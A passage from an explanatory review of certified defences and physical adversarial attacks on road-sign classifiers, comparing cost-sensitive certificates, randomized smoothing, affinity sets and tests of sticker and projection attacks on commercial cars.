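For ℓ = −1 and u = 1, an input of 0 produces an output of 0, but the method allows any output up to 0.5. This slack makes the problem solvable as a linear program, and a further calculation gives a lower bound J(x, t) on the program's minimum. The true minimum of Z_s − Z_t can't be lower than J(x, t), because the larger set allowed by the method contains all the logits the attacker can reach. An input is certified if J(x, t) ≥ 0 for every t in T_s.

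Two scores follow. The *cost-sensitive robust error* is the share of inputs from the source classes that the method can't certify:

robust error = (source-class inputs with J(x, t) < 0 for some t in T_s) / (all source-class inputs)

Subtracting it from 1 gives a lower bound on group-based robustness to an any-target goal, for the same inputs and budget. The *robust cost* also takes the size of the harm into account. For each source-class input, it adds up the costs of all the targets against which the certificate fails, and then it averages over the inputs:

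robust cost = Σ over x Σ over t ∈ T_s of C(s, t) · [J(x, t) < 0] / (all source-class inputs)

The square bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

Robust cost counts every target that may be within reach of an input, whereas group-based robustness counts each input once, however many targets it may reach. Suppose there are seven photographs of 120 km/h signs, and misreading a sign as any of seven target classes has a cost of 1. The robust cost is 1 if one photograph can reach all seven targets and the others none, and it is also 1 if every photograph can reach exactly one target. Group-based robustness is 86% in the first case, because six of the seven photographs cannot reach any target, and zero in the second.

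Robust cost also overstates the harm one altered input can do, because it adds up the costs of several possible labels when the classifier gives the input only one. In one of Zhang and Evans's tasks, the cost of reading a digit as a larger one is the square of the difference. If the method can't certify a 3 against 4, 5 or 8, that image adds 1 + 4 + 25 = 30 to the total, but a forger who alters it gains 25 at most. An operator who wants the worst harm per input should take the largest cost instead of the sum.

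### Training for the certificate

Zhang and Evans train the network to minimize

(1/N) Σ over all x of CE(x) + α Σ over s ∈ S of (1/N_s) Σ over x of class s of ln( 1 + Σ over t ∈ T_s of C(s, t) · exp(−J(x, t)) )

where CE is the ordinary cross-entropy on unaltered inputs, N_s is the number of inputs of class s and α sets the weight of robustness. With a single target of cost 1, an input adds 3.05 to the inner sum if J is −3, 0.69 if J is 0 and 0.05 if J is 3. The loss therefore keeps rewarding a wider margin after the certificate succeeds, whereas MDTRAIN, the loss of Lin and colleagues, stops at a near tie. Harmless pairs add nothing.

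The comparison network was trained with Wong and Kolter's method against all confusions. The L-infinity budget was 0.2 for MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and 2/255 for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 budget is a quarter of the one used in most of the attack experiments described earlier. The table gives the robust error for some of the tasks.

| Costly confusions | Pairs | Trained against all confusions | Trained against these |
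|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: 0 read as 2 | 1 | 0.92% | 0.31% |
| MNIST: 4 read as 9 | 1 | 10.08% | 1.02% |
| MNIST: 8 read as any other digit | 9 | 22.28% | 5.75% |
| MNIST: any other digit read as 8 | 9 | 5.24% | 0.54% |
| MNIST: ten random pairs | 10 | 5.01% | 2.18% |
| MNIST: the ten most vulnerable pairs | 10 | 11.14% | 7.02% |
| MNIST: odd digits read as any other digit | 45 | 14.45% | 9.97% |
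| CIFAR-10: frog read as bird | 1 | 19.90% | 1.20% |
| CIFAR-10: cat read as airplane | 1 | 9.30% | 2.60% |
| CIFAR-10: dog read as any other class | 9 | 57.20% | 28.90% |
| CIFAR-10: any other class read as ship | 9 | 9.42% | 3.06% |
| CIFAR-10: animals read as vehicles | 24 | 16.67% | 7.42% |
| CIFAR-10: vehicles read as animals | 24 | 12.07% | 8.00% |

On MNIST, selective training cut the robust error by 28% to 94%, with the smallest cuts on the tasks that had 45 costly pairs. Ordinary accuracy stayed about the same or better, with an error on unaltered digits of 2.5% to 3.5%, compared with 3.4% for the general network. On CIFAR-10, the error on unaltered images fell from 31.8% to between 24.8% and 31.6%, so not training against harmless confusions recovered up to seven points of accuracy.

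Protecting one target label worked better than protecting one source class, although both tasks have nine source-target pairs. On MNIST, the robust error fell by 90–94% for single targets and by about 75% for single sources. A network can make a label hard to reach by rarely outputting it for any input, like the model that never outputs "stop". Zhang and Evans report only overall accuracy for these tasks, which such a change would barely affect.

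With squared costs, training reduced the robust cost from 2.245 to 0.947 for a forger who wants larger digits, and from 3.344 to 1.549 for one who wants smaller digits. In a CIFAR-10 task, misclassifying a vehicle as an animal carried ten times the cost of misclassifying it as another vehicle, and the robust cost fell from 4.183 to 3.095.

Another experiment tested whether ordinary cost-sensitive training, which weights the network's natural mistakes by their cost, would be enough. It added small costs of 0.1 for digits read as smaller ones. The weighting lowered the average cost of mistakes on unaltered digits from 0.054 to 0.016, but the robust cost was 85.197 with or without it. That is the highest value this cost matrix allows on the MNIST test set, so the method could not certify any image against any costly digit. The networks trained for certificates had robust costs of 1.982 when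 trained against all confusions and 0.915 when trained against the costly ones.

The figure of 85.197 also shows that a failed certificate is weak evidence that an attack exists. An attacker probably could not turn every 0 into every other digit, but the bounds are too loose to rule it out unless training has kept them tight. The bounds become looser and take more computation as the network grows, and Zhang and Evans acknowledge that their technique is limited to "toy models" and simple budgets.

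### Certifying a vote under noise

A different kind of certificate, based on randomized smoothing, works with much larger networks. *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, by Xin, Chen and colleagues, adapts it to cost matrices. The paper first appeared in 2023, and the results below come from the version presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2025.

*Randomized smoothing* builds a new classifier from any existing one. It makes many copies of an image and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value in each copy. The original classifier labels the copies, and the new one, called the *smoothed classifier*, outputs the most common label. The probability that a noisy copy gets label k is denoted p_k.

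A small alteration can't change these probabilities much, because the noisy copies of the altered image largely overlap with those of the original. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations of a normal distribution, so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.84 becomes about 1. An alteration of L2 length r can raise or lower Φ⁻¹(p_k) by at most r/σ. The change reaches this limit when the classifier outputs k on exactly one side of a flat boundary and the alteration moves the image straight towards the boundary or away from it.

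The certificate follows in a few steps. Let A be the winning label for the unaltered image.

1. After an alteration of length r, the score Φ⁻¹ of label A is at least Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ.
2. The score of a target t is at most Φ⁻¹(p_t) + r/σ.
3. Label A therefore stays ahead of t as long as Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ > Φ⁻¹(p_t) + r/σ.
4. Solving for r, and using the target with the highest probability, gives the *groupwise certified radius*:

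R_T = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(max over t ∈ T_s of p_t) ]

No alteration shorter than R_T can produce a label in the target set. If T_s contains every wrong label, R_T is the ordinary certified radius, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter derived in 2019. If T_s contains a single label, R_T is what Xin and colleagues call the *pairwise* radius.

The groupwise radius is larger than the ordinary one exactly when the runner-up is a harmless label. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the classifier labels noisy copies of a 120 km/h sign "120" with probability 0.70, "100" with probability 0.22 and "60", the most likely label in the target set, with probability 0.04. The ordinary radius is 0.25 × (0.52 + 0.77) = 0.32. The groupwise radius is 0.25 × (0.52 + 1.75) = 0.57. With a budget of 0.5, the sign is certified against an attacker who wants the car to brake, but not against every misreading.

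Xin and colleagues set the radius to zero if the smoothed classifier misclassifies the unaltered image, even if the error is harmless. A 120 km/h sign classified as 100 therefore counts as a failure. Zhang and Evans would certify that sign as long as the score for "120" stayed above the scores for all seven target classes. The share of images that Xin and colleagues certify can never exceed the accuracy on the source classes, so it is a more cautious estimate of group-based robustness.

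### Estimating the probabilities

Nobody can compute p_A and p_t exactly, so the method estimates them from a finite number of noisy copies:

1. Label a small batch of copies and take the most common label as A.
2. Label a larger, independent batch and count how often each label occurs.
3. From the counts, compute a lower confidence bound for p_A and an upper confidence bound for each target's probability. If the permitted risk of error is α, half goes to p_A and the targets share the other half equally.
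4. Put the lower bound for p_A and the largest of the upper bounds into the formula for R_T.
5. Also compute the standard estimate, σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A), which skips the targets and assumes that all the other votes went to one rival.
6. Return the larger of the two radii, or abstain if neither is positive.

In the example, the standard estimate would be only 0.26 even if p_A were known exactly, because it assumes the remaining 30% of the votes all belong to one label. It can still give a larger radius when one target holds most of those votes, since it needs to estimate only one probability. For cats in CIFAR-10, it gave the larger radius in about 1–2% of cases with one target and in 18–22% with all nine.

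Xin and colleagues prove that their estimate of R_T is valid with confidence 1 − α. The algorithm returns the larger of two estimates, either of which could be too high. A union bound shows that the returned radius is too high with probability at most 1.5α. A tester can restore the stated confidence by choosing a smaller α.

### What smoothing certifies in practice

The certificate needs no special training, so the benefit of a shorter target list can be measured on a single network. Xin and colleagues trained a ResNet-56 on noisy CIFAR-10 images, treating all errors equally. With σ and the L2 budget both at 0.5, they certified 22.3% of cats against all nine wrong labels, 33.6% against "bird", "deer" and "dog", and 50.4% against "dog" alone. On Imagenette, a set of ten easily recognised ImageNet classes, they certified 64.6% of gas pumps against all wrong labels, 75.6% against three, and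 88.5% against "church" alone.

Their training method, Margin-CS, raises these shares further. It adds two penalties to the cross-entropy on noisy images. One penalizes small pairwise radii for source-class images, in proportion to the cost of the pair. The other penalizes small radii for all other images, with a lower ceiling. They compared Margin-CS with four methods that ignore costs, and with versions of three of these that give source-class images more weight. The table gives the best certified share in each group.

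| Source and targets | Ignoring costs | Reweighted | Margin-CS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat read as dog | 58.0% | 80.4% | 92.4% |
| Cat read as bird, deer or dog | 45.2% | 75.3% | 80.4% |
| Cat read as any other class | 27.3% | 53.5% | 54.8% |
| Bird or deer read as any other class | 30.2% | 43.3% | 46.8% |
| Gas pump read as church | 90.2% | 91.1% | 94.7% |
| Gas pump read as church, chain saw or garbage truck | 79.2% | 83.0% | 86.3% |
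| Gas pump read as any other class | 64.6% | 73.3% | 81.1% |
| Chain saw or gas pump read as any other class | 59.2% | 68.9% | 72.0% |

Reweighting alone produced most of the gain on CIFAR-10. Margin-CS added 12 points when the only costly confusion was cat for dog, but just over one point when every confusion of a cat was costly. On Imagenette, Margin-CS also preserved more of the ordinary accuracy than reweighting did.

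The certified shares are a safer basis for comparison than the robust costs in the same paper. With only one costly pair, the robust cost should equal that pair's cost times the uncertified share. On the cat-and-dog task, the ratio between the two ranges from 0.29 to 1.58 across the eight methods, so the published costs can't all follow from the definition.

Margin-CS's main advantage over Zhang and Evans's method is accuracy. With an L2 budget of 0.25, cats as the source class and one target class to guard against, the older method certified 92.4% of cats and classified 61.2% of all images correctly, while Margin-CS reached 93.5% and 80.9%. The older method also couldn't handle Imagenette.

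Smoothing also scales to the full ImageNet. With "street sign" as the source class and every other label as a target, Margin-CS certified 84% of the images, compared with 70% for the best method that ignores costs. For "traffic light" it certified 76%, slightly less than the best reweighted method's 78%. Its overall accuracy was about 54%, about five points below the best method that ignores costs. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so differences of a few points in a single class's results mean little.

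The results were less encouraging on HAM10k, a set of 10,015 photographs of skin lesions, where reading a malignant lesion as benign was weighted ten times as heavily as the reverse. The certified share rose to 34.4%, from 21.1% with the best method that treats all errors equally. Even without an attack, the classifier recognised only 41.3% of malignant lesions, and certification does not help with those it already misreads.

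### Protection by saying "cat" more often

Margin-CS protected cats partly by classifying more dogs as cats. When the cost matrix penalized every misclassification of a cat, the error on unaltered cats was 11.1%, compared with 40.1% for a network trained by one of the methods that ignore the cost matrix. The share of unaltered dogs classified as cats rose from 13.6% to 44.3%. Xin and colleagues consider this increase acceptable because the cost matrix assigns no penalty to classifying a dog as a cat.

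A network can also make a source class hard to attack by giving its label to doubtful images of other classes, the counterpart of the model that never predicts "stop". If a defender protected 120 km/h signs this way, the network might classify real 80 km/h signs as 120, with no attacker involved. Overall accuracy would hardly reveal these errors, because a gain on one class can offset much of the loss on another, as it did with cats and dogs. A tester should therefore check the full table of errors on unaltered images.

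### Taking labels out of reach

A defender can also redesign the classifier to limit which misclassifications are possible. In *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness*, Chandrasekaran, Tang and colleagues (2019) sort road signs by shape before a second classifier chooses among the signs of that shape. They get the shape from lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, so altering the sign's colours doesn't affect it. An attacker who can't change the shape can only make the classifier mistake the sign for another of the same shape. Chandrasekaran, Tang and colleagues also find that a classifier with fewer labels tends to have a larger certified radius under randomized smoothing.

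Checking a sign's shape would help only a little against the braking attacker. A German speed limit sign is round and a stop sign is octagonal, but "no entry", "no vehicles" and all the lower speed limits are round too. For a 120 km/h sign, a reliable shape check would remove only the stop sign from the seven useful targets. The guarantee also depends on the shape classifier being right, since an error there sends the sign to the wrong group.

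### Labels that may touch

Leino and Fredrikson have the defender list *affinity sets*, each a set of labels among which the defender can accept confusion. A margin must separate any two labels that share no affinity set, so that no alteration within the attacker's budget can change the prediction from one to the other.

Let F^k(x) be the set of the k labels with the highest logits. An input is *affinity robust* if, for some k, this set stays the same under every permitted alteration and lies within one affinity set. The order of the labels inside it may change, so the guarantee applies to a set such as "highway or river" rather than to a single label.

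The certificate uses a *Lipschitz constant* K_ji, which is a limit on how fast the difference between logits j and i can change per unit of L2 distance. Within a budget ε, the difference can shrink by at most ε·K_ji. The method therefore computes, for each k,

mᵏ(x) = smallest value of Z_j − (Z_i + ε·K_ji), over j in F^k(x) and i outside it.

If mᵏ(x) is positive, no label outside the top k can overtake any label in it. The method takes the largest mᵏ(x) among the values of k for which F^k(x) is contained in an affinity set. If none is positive, the classifier outputs a reject label. This builds on *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021), which introduced the reject label for ordinary robustness.

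In the earlier example, the logits are 5.0 for "120", 4.2 for "100", 3.1 for "60", 2.9 for "stop" and 0.5 for "no entry". Suppose ε·K is 1.0 for every pair of labels. For k = 1, the margin is 5.0 − (4.2 + 1.0) = −0.2, so "100" might overtake "120". For k = 2, the margin is 4.2 − (3.1 + 1.0) = 0.1, so neither "60" nor any label below it can overtake either of the top two. If "120" and "100" share an affinity set, the sign is certified. An attacker may be able to switch the prediction between them, but can't make the car brake hard.

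The rule rejects some safe inputs. If "60" had a logit of 3.5, the margin for k = 2 would be 4.2 − 4.5 = −0.3, and the classifier would reject the sign because the rule requires *both* "120" and "100" to stay ahead of every outsider. Yet "60" could not win, because "120" would still lead it by at least 0.5 after any permitted alteration.

Affinity sets can overlap, so they fit the braking goal better than the separate families of Ma and colleagues do. For the eight speed limits, five sets allow exactly those pairs in which the lower limit is more than half the higher one:

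- 20 and 30
- 30 and 50
- 50, 60, 70 and 80
- 60, 70, 80 and 100
- 70, 80, 100 and 120

The speed limits "120" and "80" share a set, and so do "80" and "50", but "120" and "50" do not. If we used families instead, the same chain of harmless steps would put all eight limits in one group. Each halt sign can have its own set.

Like families, however, affinity sets treat misclassification the same in both directions. If they separate "120" from "30", they do so for both kinds of sign, although the attacker who wants to cause braking gains nothing when a 30 km/h sign is read as 120.

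Because the certificate has no direction, it depends only on the logits and not on the true class, so a system can compute it for each new input while in use. The schemes of Zhang and Evans and of Xin and colleagues choose the target set according to the true class, which is known for a test image but not for a sign on the road.

### Results with affinity sets

Leino and Fredrikson count an input as a success if the classifier certifies it and the correct label is in the certified set. All the image results use an L2 budget of 0.141, which is smaller than the budgets Xin and colleagues use. EuroSAT is a set of satellite images with ten types of land use.

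| Data and guarantee | Certified and correct | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT, ordinary | 74.9% | 20.4% |
| EuroSAT, highway and river may touch any class | 79.8% | 17.0% |
| EuroSAT, also annual and permanent crops | 81.9% | 15.1% |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 28.1% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-100, classes in the same family may touch | 32.3% | 59.9% |

Part of each gain is automatic, because a looser guarantee is easier to meet. Training for the particular affinity sets also seems to help. A CIFAR-100 network trained to certify any set of up to five labels rejected 56.2% of the images, and 22% of the sets it certified included labels from more than one family. If it had rejected those too, its total would have been about 66%, whereas the network trained with the families rejected 59.9%.

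The EuroSAT sets would make a poor security goal. Leino and Fredrikson gave each class c the set {c, highway, river} because roads, rivers and fields often appear in the same picture, which makes the "correct" label partly arbitrary. A highway image may therefore be certified together with any other class, and the guarantee doesn't prevent an attacker from making the classifier output that class.

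Their aircraft example is closer to a safety requirement. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for drones that gives one of five instructions, from "hard left" through "clear of conflict" to "hard right". An alteration within the budget may change an instruction to a neighbouring one, but it must not turn "hard left" into "right". The network certified and correctly classified 74.9% of the inputs and rejected 19.5%. An older tool by Gopinath and colleagues took an average of 7.6 hours for each input it certified and timed out after 12 hours on 16% of inputs. The new certificate takes milliseconds for a whole batch. These times are not strictly comparable, because the older tool looked for the largest safe radius around each input and the newer one checked a fixed budget. The data were synthetic, with labels from a publicly available network.

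### From tested images to a whole class

In *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024) prove a guarantee for a whole source class against one target class, whereas certificates for individual test images guarantee nothing about other images. They define the network's confidence as the gap between the highest logit and the next. Their program, VHAGaR, searches for the lowest threshold δ such that no input the network assigns to the source class with confidence of at least δ can be moved to the target class.

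In one experiment, the alteration was a black 3-by-3-pixel square in the centre of an MNIST image, and the forbidden error was classifying a 2 as a 3. VHAGaR found the exact threshold within its three-hour limit. Such a square resembles a sticker more than a small change to every pixel does.

The guarantee extends easily to a target set. If δ_t is the threshold for target t, an input whose confidence is at least the largest δ_t over T_s is safe from every label in the set. A deployed system could check this by comparing the network's confidence on each sign with that largest threshold. But the search covers every possible image, including meaningless noise, so the threshold may be higher than real signs would require. The search also runs only on small networks so far. Like affinity robustness, the method starts from the label the network gives, which may already be wrong.

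### What certificates can prove about a joint goal

None of these schemes can represent a joint goal. A cost matrix assigns a penalty to each pair of classes, an affinity set lists the labels that one input may receive, and a certified radius applies to one image.

Pairwise certificates can still prove that the vault stays shut. In the earlier example, burglar 1 can pass for Anna, Ben and Carla, while burglars 2 and 3 can pass only for Anna. Suppose a tester certifies the other four pairs of burglar and staff member but can't certify these five. Every burglar then has at least one uncertified target, so the cost-sensitive robust error is 100%. But the vault opens only if three different burglars pass for three members of staff at the same time. The tester assumes that every uncertified pair works and computes the largest matching, which has two pairs. Since the attacker can't use a certified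 pair, no joint attack on these photographs can produce the three pairs needed.

The robust cost would rank the two gangs in the wrong order. With a cost of 1 per pair, this gang has a robust cost of 5/3. The other gang, in which each burglar can pass for one different member of staff, has a robust cost of only 1, but its three uncertified pairs form a matching, so it may be able to open the vault.

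A tester who uses randomized smoothing this way has to account for the number of certificates. If each certificate may be wrong with probability α, the probability that at least one of 500 is wrong can be as high as 500α. Computing each certificate with an error probability of α/500 instead keeps the combined probability at or below α.

The matching argument works because each burglar's disguise is independent of the others, so pairs that are achievable separately are also achievable together. If the alterations are linked, as when one sticker design has to work on every sign, the argument is still valid but too pessimistic.

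Proving that no single design fools the classifier on all the signs requires reasoning about several runs of the network at once, which is called *relational verification*. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) develops a method for this kind of property and tests it on global robustness, which compares the network's outputs on pairs of inputs. It does not test the method on an attack that succeeds only if several misreadings occur together.

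## Real road signs and real access systems

Most group-based scores come from digitally altered, cropped photographs. In a car, the software has to find the sign in a street scene, combine readings from many video frames, and may also compare the result with a map before it slows the car or shows the driver a symbol. An attack that works on a cropped photograph can fail at any of these steps, though some steps can also make its effect worse.

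### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, designed stickers that made a classifier label a real American stop sign as a speed limit sign. A sticker has to work from many distances and angles, and a printer can't reproduce every colour, so the team searched for one pattern that worked well on average across many photographs of the sign and added a penalty for unprintable colours. They confined the stickers to patches that look like graffiti, because people are used to seeing vandalised signs.

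The researchers trained two classifiers, one on 17 kinds of American sign and the other on German signs, with American stop signs replacing the German ones. In the standing tests, they photographed the sign from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away. In the driving tests, a phone on a car filmed the sign at up to 20 mph, and the classifier labelled every tenth frame.

| Classifier and alteration | Label the attacker wanted | Success, standing | Success, driving |
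|---|---|---|---|
| American, poster over a stop sign | 45 mph | 100% | 100% |
| American, abstract stickers on a stop sign | 45 mph | 100% | 84.8% |
| American, graffiti stickers on a stop sign | 45 mph | 66.7% | |
| German, abstract stickers on a stop sign | 80 km/h | 80% | 87.5% |
| American, poster over a right-turn sign | stop | 73.3% | |

These targeted scores count only the attacker's chosen label, but an attacker who wants a car to run a stop sign would accept other labels too. In the fourth row, the German classifier failed to output the chosen label from three positions. From one of those, it output "keep right", which wouldn't stop the car either. Counting that output as a success raises the success rate from 12 of 15 positions to 13 of 15.

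The right-turn sign is closer to the goal of an attacker who wants the car to brake. The classifier labeled it "stop" from 11 positions and "yield" from one other. Only one of the 11 "stop" classifications had a confidence above 50%, and the lowest was 13%. A car that ignored classifications below 50% would have braked at one of the 15 positions.

Eykholt and colleagues also cropped every image by hand so that the sign filled the frame as it had during the search. When they cropped more loosely, the abstract stickers produced the chosen label 70% of the time on the American classifier and 60% on the German one. The classifiers still misclassified the sign 90% and 100% of the time, respectively, so the looser crop mostly changed which wrong label they gave. An attacker who accepts any label that keeps the car moving would therefore succeed between 70% and 90% of the time on the American classifier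 and between 60% and 100% on the German one.

Cars use a *detector*, which has to locate signs in a whole scene as well as name them. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) found that the stickers didn't fool standard detectors. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) cites that failure as evidence that attacks on digital images often don't carry over to physical objects. But Eykholt and colleagues soon made an improved version that fooled a detector called YOLO. In 2019, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* claimed the first physical attack on a commercial sign reader, using altered speed-limit signs that fooled the car consistently in real driving conditions.

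### Tests on commercial cars

An attack's success on one car is weak evidence that it will work on others. Wang, Xie and colleagues therefore tested four car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), all from brands among the 15 bestselling in the United States. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limits, with one car doing both, so there were five functions to attack.

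The team tested *hiding attacks*, which use stickers to stop the car from detecting a sign at all. They reproduced three published attacks, including one by Eykholt and colleagues, and built each against two publicly available detectors, because the cars' own software is secret. They tested the resulting six versions against five functions, for a total of 30 combinations. For each combination, they drove past the sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of a car park and checked whether the car displayed it.

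Two of the 30 combinations worked on all three drives, and the other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers reported an average of 51.6% when attacks were used on models they weren't built for.

Both successes were against the same function, one car's stop-sign reader. An attacker who can prepare several stickers needs only one that works, so it is also useful to count the functions that at least one version fooled. One in five functions was fooled at least once, three times the published rate. The exhaustive targeted attack differs from the random-target attack in the same way.

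Three drives are few for a single combination, since an attack that works on one drive in three would fail all three about 30% of the time. But the 28 failed combinations had no successes in 84 drives, so it is unlikely that most of them have substantial success rates. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign readers sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is generous because it counts all sales of five brands, although the team tested only one model from each of four brands.

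The study doesn't directly measure group-to-group misreadings. The team left attacks that turn one sign into another to future work, noting that security researchers have studied these less. Their results are still relevant to such attacks because they found an effect that applies to every attack on a moving car.

### Cars that remember a sign

The researchers displayed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the spot where the sign had been. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there, because they had stored its type and location until they passed that spot. Wang and colleagues call this *spatial memorization*.

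A hiding attack must therefore work all the way to the sign, since one clear glimpse is enough for the car to remember it. An *appearing attack*, which makes the car see a sign that isn't there, has to work only once. Divide the approach into m stretches, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and let fᵢ be the chance that the attack works in stretch i. Wang and colleagues' model is then, in simplified form:

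hiding success = f₁ · f₂ · … · fₘ

appearing success = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₘ)

If an attack has an independent 50% chance of working in each of five stretches, a hiding attack, which must work in all five, succeeds 3% of the time, while an appearing attack, which must work in only one, succeeds 97% of the time. The usual average over frames would be 50% for both.

When the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, the three hiding attacks on printed stop signs had average per-frame success rates of 57%, 87% and 48%. The memory model reduces these to 7%, 45% and 5%. The team tested one method in both a hiding and an appearing version, and the estimates on detectors it wasn't built for were 12% for hiding and 64% for appearing.

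The formulas treat the stretches as independent, which probably exaggerates the contrast. A sticker that fools a car at 20 metres may well fool it at 15 too. If all five stretches always succeeded or failed together, both kinds of attack would succeed 50% of the time. There is some reason to expect dependence, because in the tests on real cars the three drives past each sign always had the same result.

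A later test fits the prediction that appearing attacks are easier. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make pictures that resemble street art or advertisements but that detectors identify as signs. They drove two commercial cars past the pictures, ten times for each arrangement. In 97% of the drives, the car displayed a 5 km/h limit or a "children crossing" sign. The attack and the signs differ from those in the hiding tests, so the result doesn't show that memory explains the gap.

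Hiding and appearing attacks also fit the pair notation if the tester adds a "no sign" class. Hiding a stop sign is then (stop, no sign), and making one appear is (no sign, stop). If an attacker wants a car to run a stop sign, his target set should include "no sign" as well as the speed limits. The attacker who wants the car to brake should have "no sign" in his source set, because a poster on a bare wall helps him as much as a misread 120 km/h sign. A test that uses only cropped images of signs omits these pairs.

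When a car misreads one sign as another, the outcome depends on which of its conflicting readings it keeps. Wang and colleagues point out that if the car keeps its first reading, what matters is the label it reads in the stretch of road farthest from the sign. If later readings replace earlier ones, what matters for a speed limit is the label it reads in the nearest stretch. An any-target attacker then needs a useful label only in the stretch that matters, so it makes no difference if the car reads "stop" from one distance and "60" from another.

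That freedom can help the attacker less if the car takes a vote over frames, as Eykholt and colleagues expected cars to do. Suppose an attacker wants a car to brake, and the car reads a 120 km/h sign as "120" in four frames, "stop" in three and "no entry" in three. Six of the ten readings call for braking, but "120" wins the vote. If the software voted on the action instead, "halt" would win by six to four. A per-frame score would be the same for both cars.

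### From the reading to the vehicle's response

Both studies of commercial cars recorded what the car displayed, and a wrong symbol on the dashboard does not necessarily lead to a crash. A driver who sees "5 km/h" on a motorway will probably ignore it. The danger is greater in cars that act on signs automatically, as Wang and colleagues say some Teslas do.

*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) examined this gap for hiding attacks. It tested three attacks and four detectors together with the software that tracks objects, plans a path and controls the car, and counted an attack as successful if it caused a collision or a similar outcome. It identified weaknesses that kept the older attacks from reliably doing so, and proposed a new attack to overcome them.

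Ma, Wang and colleagues ran a comparable test for false stop signs in a driving simulator. Their picture made the simulated car stop in all ten runs, while three older attacks never did. They attribute the difference mainly to detection distance. If a car detects a sign late, it has little time to react. In a separate outdoor test, a detector recognised their picture from as far as 30 metres, compared with about 15 for one of the older attacks.

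The target set should therefore be based on how the vehicle responds. A tester can list every possible reading, work out what the car would do after each one, and put the harmful readings in T_s. Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) partly follow this approach in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*. They project onto a sign an infrared pattern that people can't see but many car cameras can, and they define three goals by what the car does: brake, accelerate or ignore a stop sign.

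They then reduce each goal to single target labels. To make a car brake, the attack must get the classifier to read all higher speed limits as the lowest one. This worked up to 96.1% of the time on altered images of German signs. That figure counts a 30 km/h sign read as 20, which barely slows the car, but not a 120 km/h sign read as "stop". To make a car ignore a stop sign, they targeted each of eight speed limits separately, with an average success rate of at most 76.4%. An attacker who would accept any of the eight limits would do at least as well as that average.

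Comparing signs with a map changes the target set. Wang and colleagues found no mention of any source besides the camera for 12 of the 13 brands with sign readers in their survey. The lack of a mention is weak evidence about what the software does. Zimmer and colleagues note that maps are often missing or outdated for new roads and construction zones. They also assert, without citing a test, that a car will probably brake if it reads a limit of 20 where its map lists 80.

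A car on a motorway with a 120 km/h limit could respond in at least four ways to a sign reading that contradicts its map. According to the map, "stop", "no entry" and "no vehicles" signs do not belong on this road.

| Rule | Readings of a 120 km/h sign that make the car brake | Size of T_s |
|---|---|---|
| Always trust the sign | three halt signs, 20, 30, 50, 60 | 7 |
| Reject halt signs but trust speed limits | 20, 30, 50, 60 | 4 |
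| Trust the map whenever the two disagree | none | 0 |
| Brake hard whenever the two disagree | three halt signs, 20, 30, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 10 |

Suppose an attacker can make a classifier give a useful label to 30 of 100 photographs of 120 km/h signs, and in 18 of those 30, the only useful label the attacker can produce is "stop sign". Group-based robustness is 70% under the first rule and 88% under the second, which doesn't count stop signs as a success. The last rule also counts photographs that can be misclassified only as 70, 80 or 100 km/h signs, so robustness may fall below 70%.

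The third rule looks safest against this attacker, but like the model that never outputs "stop", it avoids the attack by ignoring real signs, such as a limit of 60 at roadworks that the map doesn't show. The last rule makes even a small misreading dangerous, so adding a map check without changing the target set could give a falsely reassuring score.

Some newer driving systems use a vision-language model, which describes the scene in words and explains its driving decisions. A tester would list harmful actions for these systems, such as braking hard on an open road, instead of harmful labels. Studies from 2025 mostly set broader goals. *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) counts an attack as successful if the model's answers get worse or the car behaves in ways that risk an accident, and names patches on road signs as a possible method. This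 score doesn't distinguish a model that brakes needlessly from one that runs a stop sign.

*Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports physical camouflage patterns that produce wrong driving commands in several models and scenarios. In April 2026, *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* examined whether attacks transfer between such models and called printed patches a major concern. These models also make mistakes without being attacked. *LMAD* (2025), which introduces one such model, reports that they have difficulty with indistinct signs such as "no entry", one of the braking attacker's targets. A tester would need to measure how often these errors occur without an attack before attributing them to an attacker.

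Small academic classifiers also remain in use. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), which puts patches along the edge of a sign, printed its altered signs on A4 paper, much smaller than real signs, and photographed them. The attack's success rate fell with distance.

### Why not just remove the sign?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) object in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign has much easier options than carefully computed stickers, which take expertise and may not work on the car that comes along. They can put a bag over the sign, knock it down or cover it with a picture of another sign. None of these requires knowledge of machine learning, and knocking the sign down works against every classifier in any light.

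They add that wind knocks signs over too, and that people wear shirts with road signs printed on them, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing and spurious signs even if nobody attacks it. On this view, the right defence is a vehicle that drives safely after misreading a sign. A classifier that resists tiny alterations but reads ordinary signs less well isn't obviously an improvement.

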